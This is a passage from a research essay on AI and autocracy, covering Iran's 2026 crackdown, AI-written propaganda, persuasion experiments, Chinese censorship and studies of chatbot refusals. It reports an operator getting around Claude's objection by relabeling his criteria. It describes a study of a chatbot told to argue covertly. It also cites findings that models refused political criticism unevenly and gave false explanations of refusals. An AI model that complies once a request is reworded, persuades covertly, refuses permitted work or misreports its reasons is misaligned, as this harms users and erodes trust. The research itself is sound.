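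Guriev told Democracy Paradox that he had no empirical answer as to which regimes will go this way. Spin dictatorships are recent and few have ended, so there are hardly any transitions to study.

### Iran, January 2026

Iran's rulers never stopped ruling by fear. They answered the protests of 2022 and 2023 with shootings and televised confessions. The events of January 2026 show how far such a regime will still go, and how it combines publicity with concealment.

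Protests over Iran's collapsing economy began on December 28, 2025 and reached all 31 provinces. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the government was conciliatory at first, and the president spoke of listening to the protesters' demands. On the evening of January 8 the government cut off the internet and all telephone lines. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw them fire on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns.

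Nobody has a reliable total of the dead. The Iranian government announced 3,117 deaths, and Al-Monitor's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6000* (2026) reports its claim that most were security personnel and bystanders killed by "rioters". HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency, counts only deaths it can corroborate. HRANA's *The Crimson Winter* (2026) confirms 7,007 in the first fifty days, including 207 from the security forces or the government side, and lists another 11,744 cases under review. If all of those were confirmed, the total would be 18,751, which is within the range of 12,000 to 20,000 given in the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* (2026), a briefing on the crackdown.

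Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based abroad, reported a higher figure of more than 36,500 deaths on January 8 and 9 alone, citing documents and sources that others could not verify at the time. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. That is possible, since the UN mission has had no access to the country, but far fewer deaths have been documented so far.

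HRANA's confirmed count includes 6,800 dead civilians. Ali Khamenei was Supreme Leader for almost 37 years, until an airstrike killed him at the end of February. Averaged over that time, those deaths alone come to about 185 a year, more than eighteen times the threshold of ten in Guriev and Treisman's dataset.

The official figures for arrests are no more consistent. Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026) reports that the national police chief put the number at 6,000 in September. But in February the judiciary had said it had 10,538 people up for prosecution. Perhaps the police chief counted only arrests by his own force. HRANA counts 53,777 arrests.

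The regime hid its killings but publicized the punishment of detained protesters. The blackout kept people in one city from knowing what was happening in others. Witnesses told the UN mission that officials would release bodies only if families kept silent about the cause of death or agreed to say that terrorists had killed their relatives. State television broadcast confessions by detained protesters, including a 16-year-old girl. Nine months later, Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) found state media still running confessions, re-enacted crimes and news of executions. Many Iranians told Reuters that this was working and that people who wanted to protest were too frightened.

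So one government can apply both Lee Kuan Yew's rule of never being seen to kill and Franco's rule of always being seen to punish to the same protesters. The distinction between fear and spin describes particular acts better than whole regimes. The method also worked, at least at first. The country bulletin records a single protest between January 14 and 28. Anastasopoulos and Lian stress that technology did not save the regime. After street cameras failed to keep millions of people at home, the regime cleared them from the streets with live ammunition.

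### The trend that AI joins

Ratings of repression have worsened. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, which draws on yearly assessments by country experts, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It finds that torture of political opponents has become substantially worse in 33 countries. According to the institute, about 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more autocratic, up from 9% in 2005. Democracy Without Borders, summarizing the report, says that governments are censoring the media in 32 of the 44 countries becoming more autocratic and repressing civil society in 30.

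These figures don't contradict the long decline. They record the direction of change, include democracies, and rest on experts' judgments, whereas Guriev and Treisman estimated the number of dead and jailed. A country can be worse than it was in 2015 and still far milder than in 1980. Ekiert and Dasanaike, who think dictatorship is returning, agree that today's regimes have not committed crimes on the scale of Stalin's or Mao's. Their evidence is about institutions, and they made no new count of killings or prisoners. Of fifteen countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia that were at least partly authoritarian in 2005, they classify eight as absolute dictatorships now.

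The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI) is a German foundation's regular assessment of developing and formerly communist countries. Its *Repression meets resistance* finds that repression under authoritarian rule has kept rising over twenty years, which is harder to reconcile with the decline. Those years include several in which Guriev and Treisman found mass killing becoming rarer. Both findings can be true if lesser forms of coercion spread while killing declined, and Guriev and Treisman's own data suggest this happened. Between the early 1990s and 2012, the share of contested elections in non-democracies that brought allegations of state harassment of opposition candidates rose from 29% to 45%.

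It is unclear whether the recent worsening will last. In *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman told Gultasli that no indicator can distinguish a lasting change in trend from a temporary cycle while it is happening, and that people have wrongly announced the end of democracy in every earlier downturn.

AI therefore reaches autocracies where political killing is usually rarer than it was two generations ago, but where harassment and censorship were already growing and some rulers had gone back to open force. Turkey's mass arrests came six years before ChatGPT and Putin's turn to open force came nine months before it, so language models had no part in either. If repression grows in a country whose police have just bought AI tools, the useful comparison is with similar regimes that have not bought them, because repression has been growing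 in many of those too.

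## Making propaganda with AI: cost, reach and effect

AI has made propaganda very cheap to write. A ruler gains from this only if people see the propaganda and then think or act differently, and a lower cost guarantees neither. Most of the covert campaigns that AI companies have exposed reached few people. Two experiments from 2026 found that a chatbot can change minds in a long conversation, but the participants were paid volunteers in Britain and the United States who were not talking to their government.

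### What the writing costs

In 2017 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese state fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Developers charge for text by the token, a unit of roughly three-quarters of an English word. If each post takes 100 tokens, a year's posts would take about 45 billion tokens. Generating them with a model would cost about $45,000 at $1 per million tokens, or about $450,000 at $10 per million.

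If a person needs one minute per post, the same posts would occupy about 3,700 people full time. At a hypothetical wage of $10,000 a year, their pay would total $37 million. AI would save about 99% of that, even at the higher price.

But China's government probably never paid a bill like that, because the writing was already nearly free. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that much of the country's organized commenting relies on government employees and volunteers, including a part-time network of 20 million people run through the Communist Youth League. Divided among those volunteers, 448 million posts a year come to about 22 each.

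The sum also leaves out most of what a campaign needs, including accounts to post from. Platforms look for groups of fake accounts that act together. GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose internal documents leaked in 2025, responds by running each fake person from a single device, with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone. Ohlberg points out that this makes the accounts harder to detect but takes more effort to scale up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese police who reported that platforms had taken down almost 200 of one operation's accounts in the first few days.

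Propagandists also have to get their posts in front of readers. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference, apparently in Africa, that included recruiting local agents and staging large events. The most ambitious of the user's projects had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The upper figure is more than thirteen times the cost of writing every fabricated post in China with a $1 model.

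Finally, people have to assign the work and check it. The Chinese police user claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations, and mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The "smart" commenting systems that Chinese firms sell to government offices are largely software for managing such people, which hands out talking points, times the comments and tracks who has posted.

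AI can do some of this management too. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of its Claude models describes a Russian-speaking operator who ran the content of a radio station in the Central African Republic. He had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He then had it score his staff's articles and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, he relabeled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on.

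AI saves the most where skilled writers are scarce, which Ohlberg notes is the case for Chinese firms working in foreign languages. Small groups outside government also benefit. In Bangladesh, one man used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories to promote the Awami League, which an uprising had driven from power in 2024. He intended them for video livestreams aimed at villagers.

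### Who has taken it up

Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026), in *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, conducted 93 interviews about how political elites use generative AI in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey. They conclude that local political, economic and social conditions shape adoption more than the technology's capabilities do. Elites mostly adapt propaganda methods they already used, such as bots and crudely doctored videos, to suit their own country.

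This fits how propaganda is paid for. A party that already employs people to post under false names has an immediate use for cheap posts, while one that depends on a friendly television owner has much less use for them. Interviews can show how politicians use a tool, but not whether it influences the public.

China could add AI to an unusually large existing commenting business. In 2016 the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to outbursts of public anger online. Police, courts, hospitals and universities began buying monitoring services, and many firms now compete to sell them.

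GoLaxy is one of these firms. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of its documents through a link from a colleague. Goldstein and Benson published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*. It includes plans for AI-generated personas that adapt to the person they are talking to, and files on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

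In a 2025 essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote that earlier foreign operations probably had limited impact, but that "those days are over." GoLaxy denied the allegations.

The documents are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambition than of its success. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts researchers traced from the files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. It also relies on government contracts, so it has reason to exaggerate what its products can do.

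Some of its reported work needed no language model. The AI Incident Database (2025) lists an effort in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, to track 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong. The database also lists advice on messages to weaken Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party before the election of January 2024. The party kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature. In *Manufacturing Deceit*, Saab (2024) examines other Chinese interference in the same election and cautions that the result is difficult to link to AI.

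### Whether anyone sees it

Investigators often rate how far an operation has spread on the six-step scale in Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*. In Category One, the material stays in one community on one platform. In Category Two, it reaches several platforms or several communities, but not both. In Category Three, it reaches several communities on several platforms. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media amplify it, and Category Five when celebrities or politicians do. In Category Six, it provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

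OpenAI rated the first operation below, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and Anthropic rated the next three.

| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Category | Audience found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | Short comments and cartoons about US trade policy | One | Little or no engagement |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Voter targeting, control of fake accounts, a fake news site | Two | No sign of spread to real communities |
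| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Manuals, campaign plans, fake personas, posts in six languages | Three | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, and other platforms |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff management | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram, local news outlets |
| Russian state-media desks | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | Not rated | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a television broadcast |

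The Malaysian platform was the most elaborate of these and had one of the smallest known audiences. Anthropic traced it to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. Its builders used Claude to combine census figures with millions of voter records and to choose messages about race, religion and royalty for each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X, which they first made to look as if real people had been using them.

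The customers' dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official. But the platform could generate fake views, and one request was for a million of them on the prime minister's account. A politician who buys such a service may learn very little from it about how many voters he has reached.

The three Iranian bodies were state institutions, and part of their audience was in Iran. They had Claude write operating manuals and plan campaigns, and turned security-service bulletins into posts that seemed to come from ordinary people or foreign writers. One also ran a "content factory" with dozens of activists and paid to promote its posts on more than 100 Iranian channels. So even a state with its own propaganda offices needed people to do the work and money to promote the posts.

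The Russian operations found an audience more easily because they worked for outlets that already had one. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the local branch of a Russian state news agency, used Claude to turn Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Several outlets then repeated the same story so that it looked independently confirmed. Before Moldova's election in September 2025, he spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu. An employee of another state outlet used Claude to write on-screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. Of the nine influence operations Anthropic studied, it found that those distributed by state media had the widest genuine reach.

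OpenAI came across something close to a controlled comparison. A Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six accounts each posted one. The most-seen tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen got 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts.

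The Chinese police user's own figures also show low engagement. His unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

A Russian-linked operation had more success placing a fake author's work on real news sites than attracting followers on Facebook. An operator wrote commentary under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and got it onto several African news sites. The photograph used for Godsin had earlier appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

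These findings are less reassuring about autocrats' propaganda at home than about foreign meddling. The companies can see only the operations that use their own hosted models, and the Chinese police user's reports mention teams that ran open-weight Chinese models on their own machines. He also described tens of thousands of posts on foreign networks and millions on Chinese ones, where outside investigators have the least information about who saw them.

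The Breakout Scale also suits foreign influence operations better than a government's propaganda at home. The radio station in the Central African Republic reached Category Four by broadcasting, but the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded it. Any government that owns the evening news could reach Category Four without persuading any independent editor. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that try to go viral and works poorly for others.

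Reach is also not the same as influence. Brookings, which published the scale, presents it as a way to rate an operation without measuring whether it changed anyone's behavior. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed only by comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise, which takes an experiment.

### Whether it changes minds

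*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political. Relative to that group, AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped to choose the topics and had prepared for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points, and ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7.

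The AI beat the debaters by volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had been coached against it.

The study's most useful finding for a propagandist may be that claims didn't need to be true to persuade. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims a person heard had almost no bearing on whether that person thought the other side was lying.

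Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

The results above come from people who had agreed to a long political conversation with a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's views without such an agreement. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for everyday tasks over eight weeks. After four weeks, the researchers told one group's chatbot to argue quietly against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second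 group used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. A third group used only the normal chatbot.

Velez and colleagues then treated one survey question as if it were a referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. These figures are shares of people who changed sides, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg's 13 points on a 100-point scale. On a broader index of three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

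The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. This low exposure explains only part of the difference in effect between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among users who did hear the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained case, and the covert chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat.

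Users of the covert chatbot were also somewhat more likely to call it biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

Together, the two experiments suggest that getting people to listen is now the expensive part. Suppose the government of an invented country of 50 million adults persuades 1% of them to spend 14 minutes arguing politics with its chatbot. If the chatbot is as effective as Hackenburg's, those people's opinions would move by 13 points and the national average by 0.13 points. Ten months later, about 0.02 points would remain. Each conversation takes about 2,500 output tokens, so at $1 per million tokens the replies for all 500,000 conversations would cost about $1,250, plus the cost of the text the model has to reread.

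### Where the state controls the media and people distrust it

An autocrat can partly get around the problem of attention by putting a message on every television channel and in every classroom, whether or not people asked for it. But this gives him an audience for broadcasts, not for long conversations. Velez and colleagues compare the small effect of their covert chatbot to that of campaign advertisements.

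Censorship might make the effect last longer. Hackenburg's participants could still hear the other side after the experiment, which may be one reason their opinions drifted back. Where opposing arguments are hard to find, people would have less reason to change their minds back, and the state could repeat its message as often as it liked. Neither experiment tested the effect of censorship. Velez and colleagues did test repetition, and users who had more conversations about basic income were no more persuaded than users who had fewer.

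Citizens' distrust works against a ruler who uses AI for propaganda. Velez's volunteers used a helpful assistant for a month and came to trust it more, yet some of them still became suspicious of a very mild bias. Citizens who already discount state television would have reason to treat a government chatbot the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which suggests that people may mind less than expected that a machine wrote something. But those labels did not identify a government as the source, which would be a different warning.

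The effect also depends on the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Citizens can check an informational autocrat's central claim, that he governs well, against their own wages. AI would probably help him more with subjects they can't check, such as a distant war or a foreign government's motives.

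In Guriev and Treisman's model, the cost of convincing propaganda is the price that matters. Cheaper AI output lowers that cost only to the extent that the expense came from writing.

Some propaganda doesn't need to convince anyone. King, Pan and Roberts found that the Chinese government's fabricated social media posts mostly praised the state and changed the subject, and rarely argued with critics. The right way to judge such posts is by how many people missed a story because of them, which neither experiment was designed to measure.

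The Chinese police operations went beyond distraction to harassment. Their operators falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian and circulated a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone. According to the ChatGPT user, they answered another critic's posts with abuse, provoked him into replying, and then reported his replies to X as violations. By late November 2025 X had restricted the critic's account, although OpenAI could not confirm why. According to several of the reports that the user asked ChatGPT to polish, dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether.

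## Censorship and state influence on what chatbots say

Platforms use AI to find and remove what citizens write, and states can shape the answers chatbots give citizens. Most of the evidence on both practices comes from China, because it has an unusually elaborate censorship system and detailed rules for AI.

### How AI removes a post

China's government leaves most censorship to companies. Each platform has to monitor its users' posts and delete prohibited ones, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can fine or close a platform that fails to do so. According to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, many firms employ thousands of people to do this at their own expense.

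In a typical automated system, software first checks a new post for banned words and known images. A model then estimates how likely the post is to break the rules. The platform deletes or hides posts with high scores, publishes those with low scores, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The company sets the cut-offs and can make them stricter in a politically sensitive week.

A language model can follow instructions written in ordinary language and judge what a text is about, so it can flag complaints that a keyword list may miss because they contain no banned words. In 2025 a researcher found a dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, the Chinese search company. A prompt in the dataset told a model to work as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and sort each article into one of 38 categories. The three with the highest priority were military matters, social developments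 and current affairs. According to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, the dataset's 133,000 examples included a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting entrepreneurs.

The China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had made the dataset or that regulators had ordered its categories. The prompt sorts articles only by subject, so an official announcement and an angry essay can end up in the same category. The leak therefore shows someone using a language model to monitor opinion on a large scale, but not what happened to the articles afterwards.

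The evidence that AI speeds up censorship in China is better than the evidence that it replaces human censors. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Chinese systems delete banned material within seconds. It also reviews more than 100 job postings for content censors and concludes that companies still need people for cultural and political judgment. Nobody seems to have published a count of China's censors before and after language models. State television reported in early 2025 that machines do about 60% of data labeling, but that is a different job from censorship.

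A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much labor a model could save. In the earlier example, reading ten million posts a day took about 3,500 censors. Suppose that one post in a thousand breaks the rules, and that a model correctly classifies 99% of both forbidden and harmless posts. It would flag 9,900 forbidden posts and 99,900 harmless ones. Working at the same speed, about 38 people could check the flagged posts. If the platform deleted every flagged post without checking, about nine in ten deletions would be mistakes. A regime may accept that, since a wrongful deletion harms it far less than a wrongful arrest.

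Models still miss disguised speech. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a model learns from past posts, while users keep inventing slang or move to private chats. In November 2022, protesters in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden content. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models also handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly to monitor them well. Companies have little reason to fix this for such small markets, so the Chinese state is funding minority-language models itself.

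AI also lets smaller companies censor more thoroughly. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to other firms, so a forum that could never have afforded enough human reviewers can buy the service. In Guriev and Treisman's model, cheaper censorship gives an incompetent ruler a better chance of staying in power, and private companies pay much of the cost of this censorship.

### China's rules for algorithms and chatbots

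Since March 2022, large platforms in China have had to register any recommendation system that could affect public opinion or "social mobilization". They file details of the system and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and update the filing when the system changes. The first batch of filings that the CAC published included systems from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Later rules on synthetic media require companies to label AI-generated content and to describe their security monitoring and emergency plans.

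China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before opening to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed the process.

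A 2025 national standard sets numerical thresholds for these principles. Developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check by hand at least 4,000 items from each body of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Before release, they test the model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

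The CAC also pressures companies after release. It ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025, then reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

### What Chinese chatbots answer

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations.

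When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

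Pan and Xu tested whether something other than censorship could explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap, which suggests that Chinese training data is not the main cause. The Chinese and American models behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive topics, so technical weakness does not fully explain the gap either. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one of them whose tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect. This is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Still, legal duties seem the most likely main cause.

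Companies enforce these limits partly with an old tool, filters that sit outside the model. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive questions, each in three written forms, to five Chinese chatbots. They also recorded the data passing between each service and the browser, which let them see text that the screen didn't show. They found that some filters blocked questions before the model answered, while others cut off answers or interfered with web searches. Some services sent a nearly complete answer and then replaced it with an error message.

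Ablove and colleagues explain why training a model to refuse isn't enough. The model's answers vary, users can trick it, and it can produce forbidden content in reply to a harmless question. A company that could lose its license will want an external filter as well.

The limits also apply to images and to users outside China. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models on 200 sensitive images and found censorship there as well. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in simplified Chinese, using accounts set to New York, in which three Chinese chatbots all followed the official line.

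An error message is a clumsy form of censorship because it shows users that something is being hidden. The omission of an important fact is harder to notice. When someone asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it described a government that manages the internet lawfully to create a "clean space" and never mentioned the national firewall. Such an answer suits an informational autocrat better than a refusal, just as a slow page suits him better than a blocked one, because users are less likely to recognize it as censorship.

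### State media inside foreign models

A government can influence even a chatbot it doesn't regulate, because developers train models on text from the web and censorship removes some of that text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) use "censorship bias" to mean that a model trained on censored text is less likely to express the views that censors routinely remove. They built a classifier that distinguishes sanitized Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy, and found evidence of the bias in every model they tested.

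Propaganda also adds text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced its effect through six studies:

1. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.
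2. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, which suggests that the phrases had been in their training data.
3. They trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on additional Chinese text. After 6,400 articles that the state had scripted, it gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other news from state-controlled media and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects.
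4. They asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which was which, and judged the one from the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75% of the time. On subjects other than China, the figure was about 50%.
5. They repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked, and several commercial models again answered more favorably in Chinese.
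6. They examined 37 countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live. The less free a country's press, the more a model's answers in the local language tended to favor the government, compared with its answers in English.

Only the third study changed the training data, and it used a small model that had seen little Chinese. The last result is a correlation, and people in unfree countries may write more favorably about their governments for several reasons. But the six results together are hard to explain without some influence from state media. Waight and colleagues also repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication and got similar results.

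The percentages show how often one answer was more favorable than another, not how much more favorable it was. For example, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The Chinese answer is evasive, but much less distorted than the one about Liu Xiaobo. Influence through training data appears weaker than legal control of the developer, though it reaches people whom Chinese law doesn't.

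Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional, but it gives governments a reason to try to influence chatbots deliberately. Autocrats start with an advantage because state news outlets are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and keep their articles from companies that collect training data.

### Refusing to criticize rulers

Foreign chatbots are also more reluctant to help with criticism of some governments than of others. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies. The test covered five governments that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

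For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board sent LLMs seven requests. Two asked for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for material about violence. The Board sent each request in English from Australia, five times for each of four targets in each place, and received 13,524 responses.

For the flyers and limericks, models refused 14% of requests about the five permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly between models.

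| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but refused all five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it claimed it could not criticize "any other political leader" either. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable.

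These refusals don't show that the models favor autocrats, because when the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also less likely to recommend protesting against the restrictive ones, but often because of the danger to the user. Models refused to write flyers more often than limericks, which also suggests caution, since a flyer can get somebody arrested. But the Board's users were in Australia, where an exile gains nothing from the caution that makes sense for a student in Riyadh.

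Local law does not explain the result for Taiwan, which does not enforce laws against criticism. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model had learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, as the Chinese state does.

The Board could not tell whether training data, the companies' safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the gap. Fortune (2026) notes that neither this study nor the one by Waight and colleagues shows Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. The Board tested only ten places and did not test the chatbot apps that most people use. But three of the models in the table had almost no gap, so developers can evidently avoid it. The Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models, as some social media companies already do.

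### Whether chatbots get citizens past the censors

People who ask a foreign chatbot questions would probably learn far more from it than from state television, even if the chatbot is slightly biased. The best evidence on whether people would ask comes from an experiment that predates chatbots.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Chen and Yang followed 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. They gave some students a free tool for reaching blocked websites and left a control group under ordinary censorship. Nearly half the students with the tool never used it. Among those given no other encouragement, fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to a summary of the study by Stanford's SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

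For the first four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news, with newsletters about foreign websites and then with news quizzes that offered small rewards. Students with both the tool and the encouragement went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the rewards stopped. They learned more about censored events, became more pessimistic about the economy and trusted the government less. At the end, about 23% of these newly exposed students paid to keep their access.

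Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news until they tried it, and doubt that fear had kept them from seeking it out. The students' new views did not make them more willing to protest, though, and many instead planned to study abroad.

When one student read about a sensitive event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang's simulation suggests that censorship would survive even if many more students had free access, but that giving every student both access and encouragement would eventually inform the whole student population.

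A chatbot makes answers easier to find, but people still have to want them. It could also do part of what Chen and Yang's newsletters did by adding a censored fact to its answer to an innocent question. Someone who asks why a local bank has frozen withdrawals might learn that depositors in another province tried to protest. But brief mentions may have little effect, as Velez and colleagues found with their covert chatbot.

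Most people in China can't easily use a foreign chatbot. The government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and by an older estimate, about 3% of internet users regularly pay for tools to get around the firewall. But blocking can backfire. Chen and Yang cite research by Hobbs and Roberts showing that China's sudden ban of Instagram in 2014 led many users to get such tools and then visit other blocked sites for the first time. Banning a chatbot that people depend on for homework or office work could have the same effect. Approved Chinese chatbots reduce that risk by giving people a substitute.

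The optimistic reply is stronger in autocracies that don't block foreign chatbots, because people there who ask about politics will usually get an answer that the government didn't write. It is unknown how many people ask, but Chen and Yang's results are a reason to expect that few will unless somebody encourages them to.

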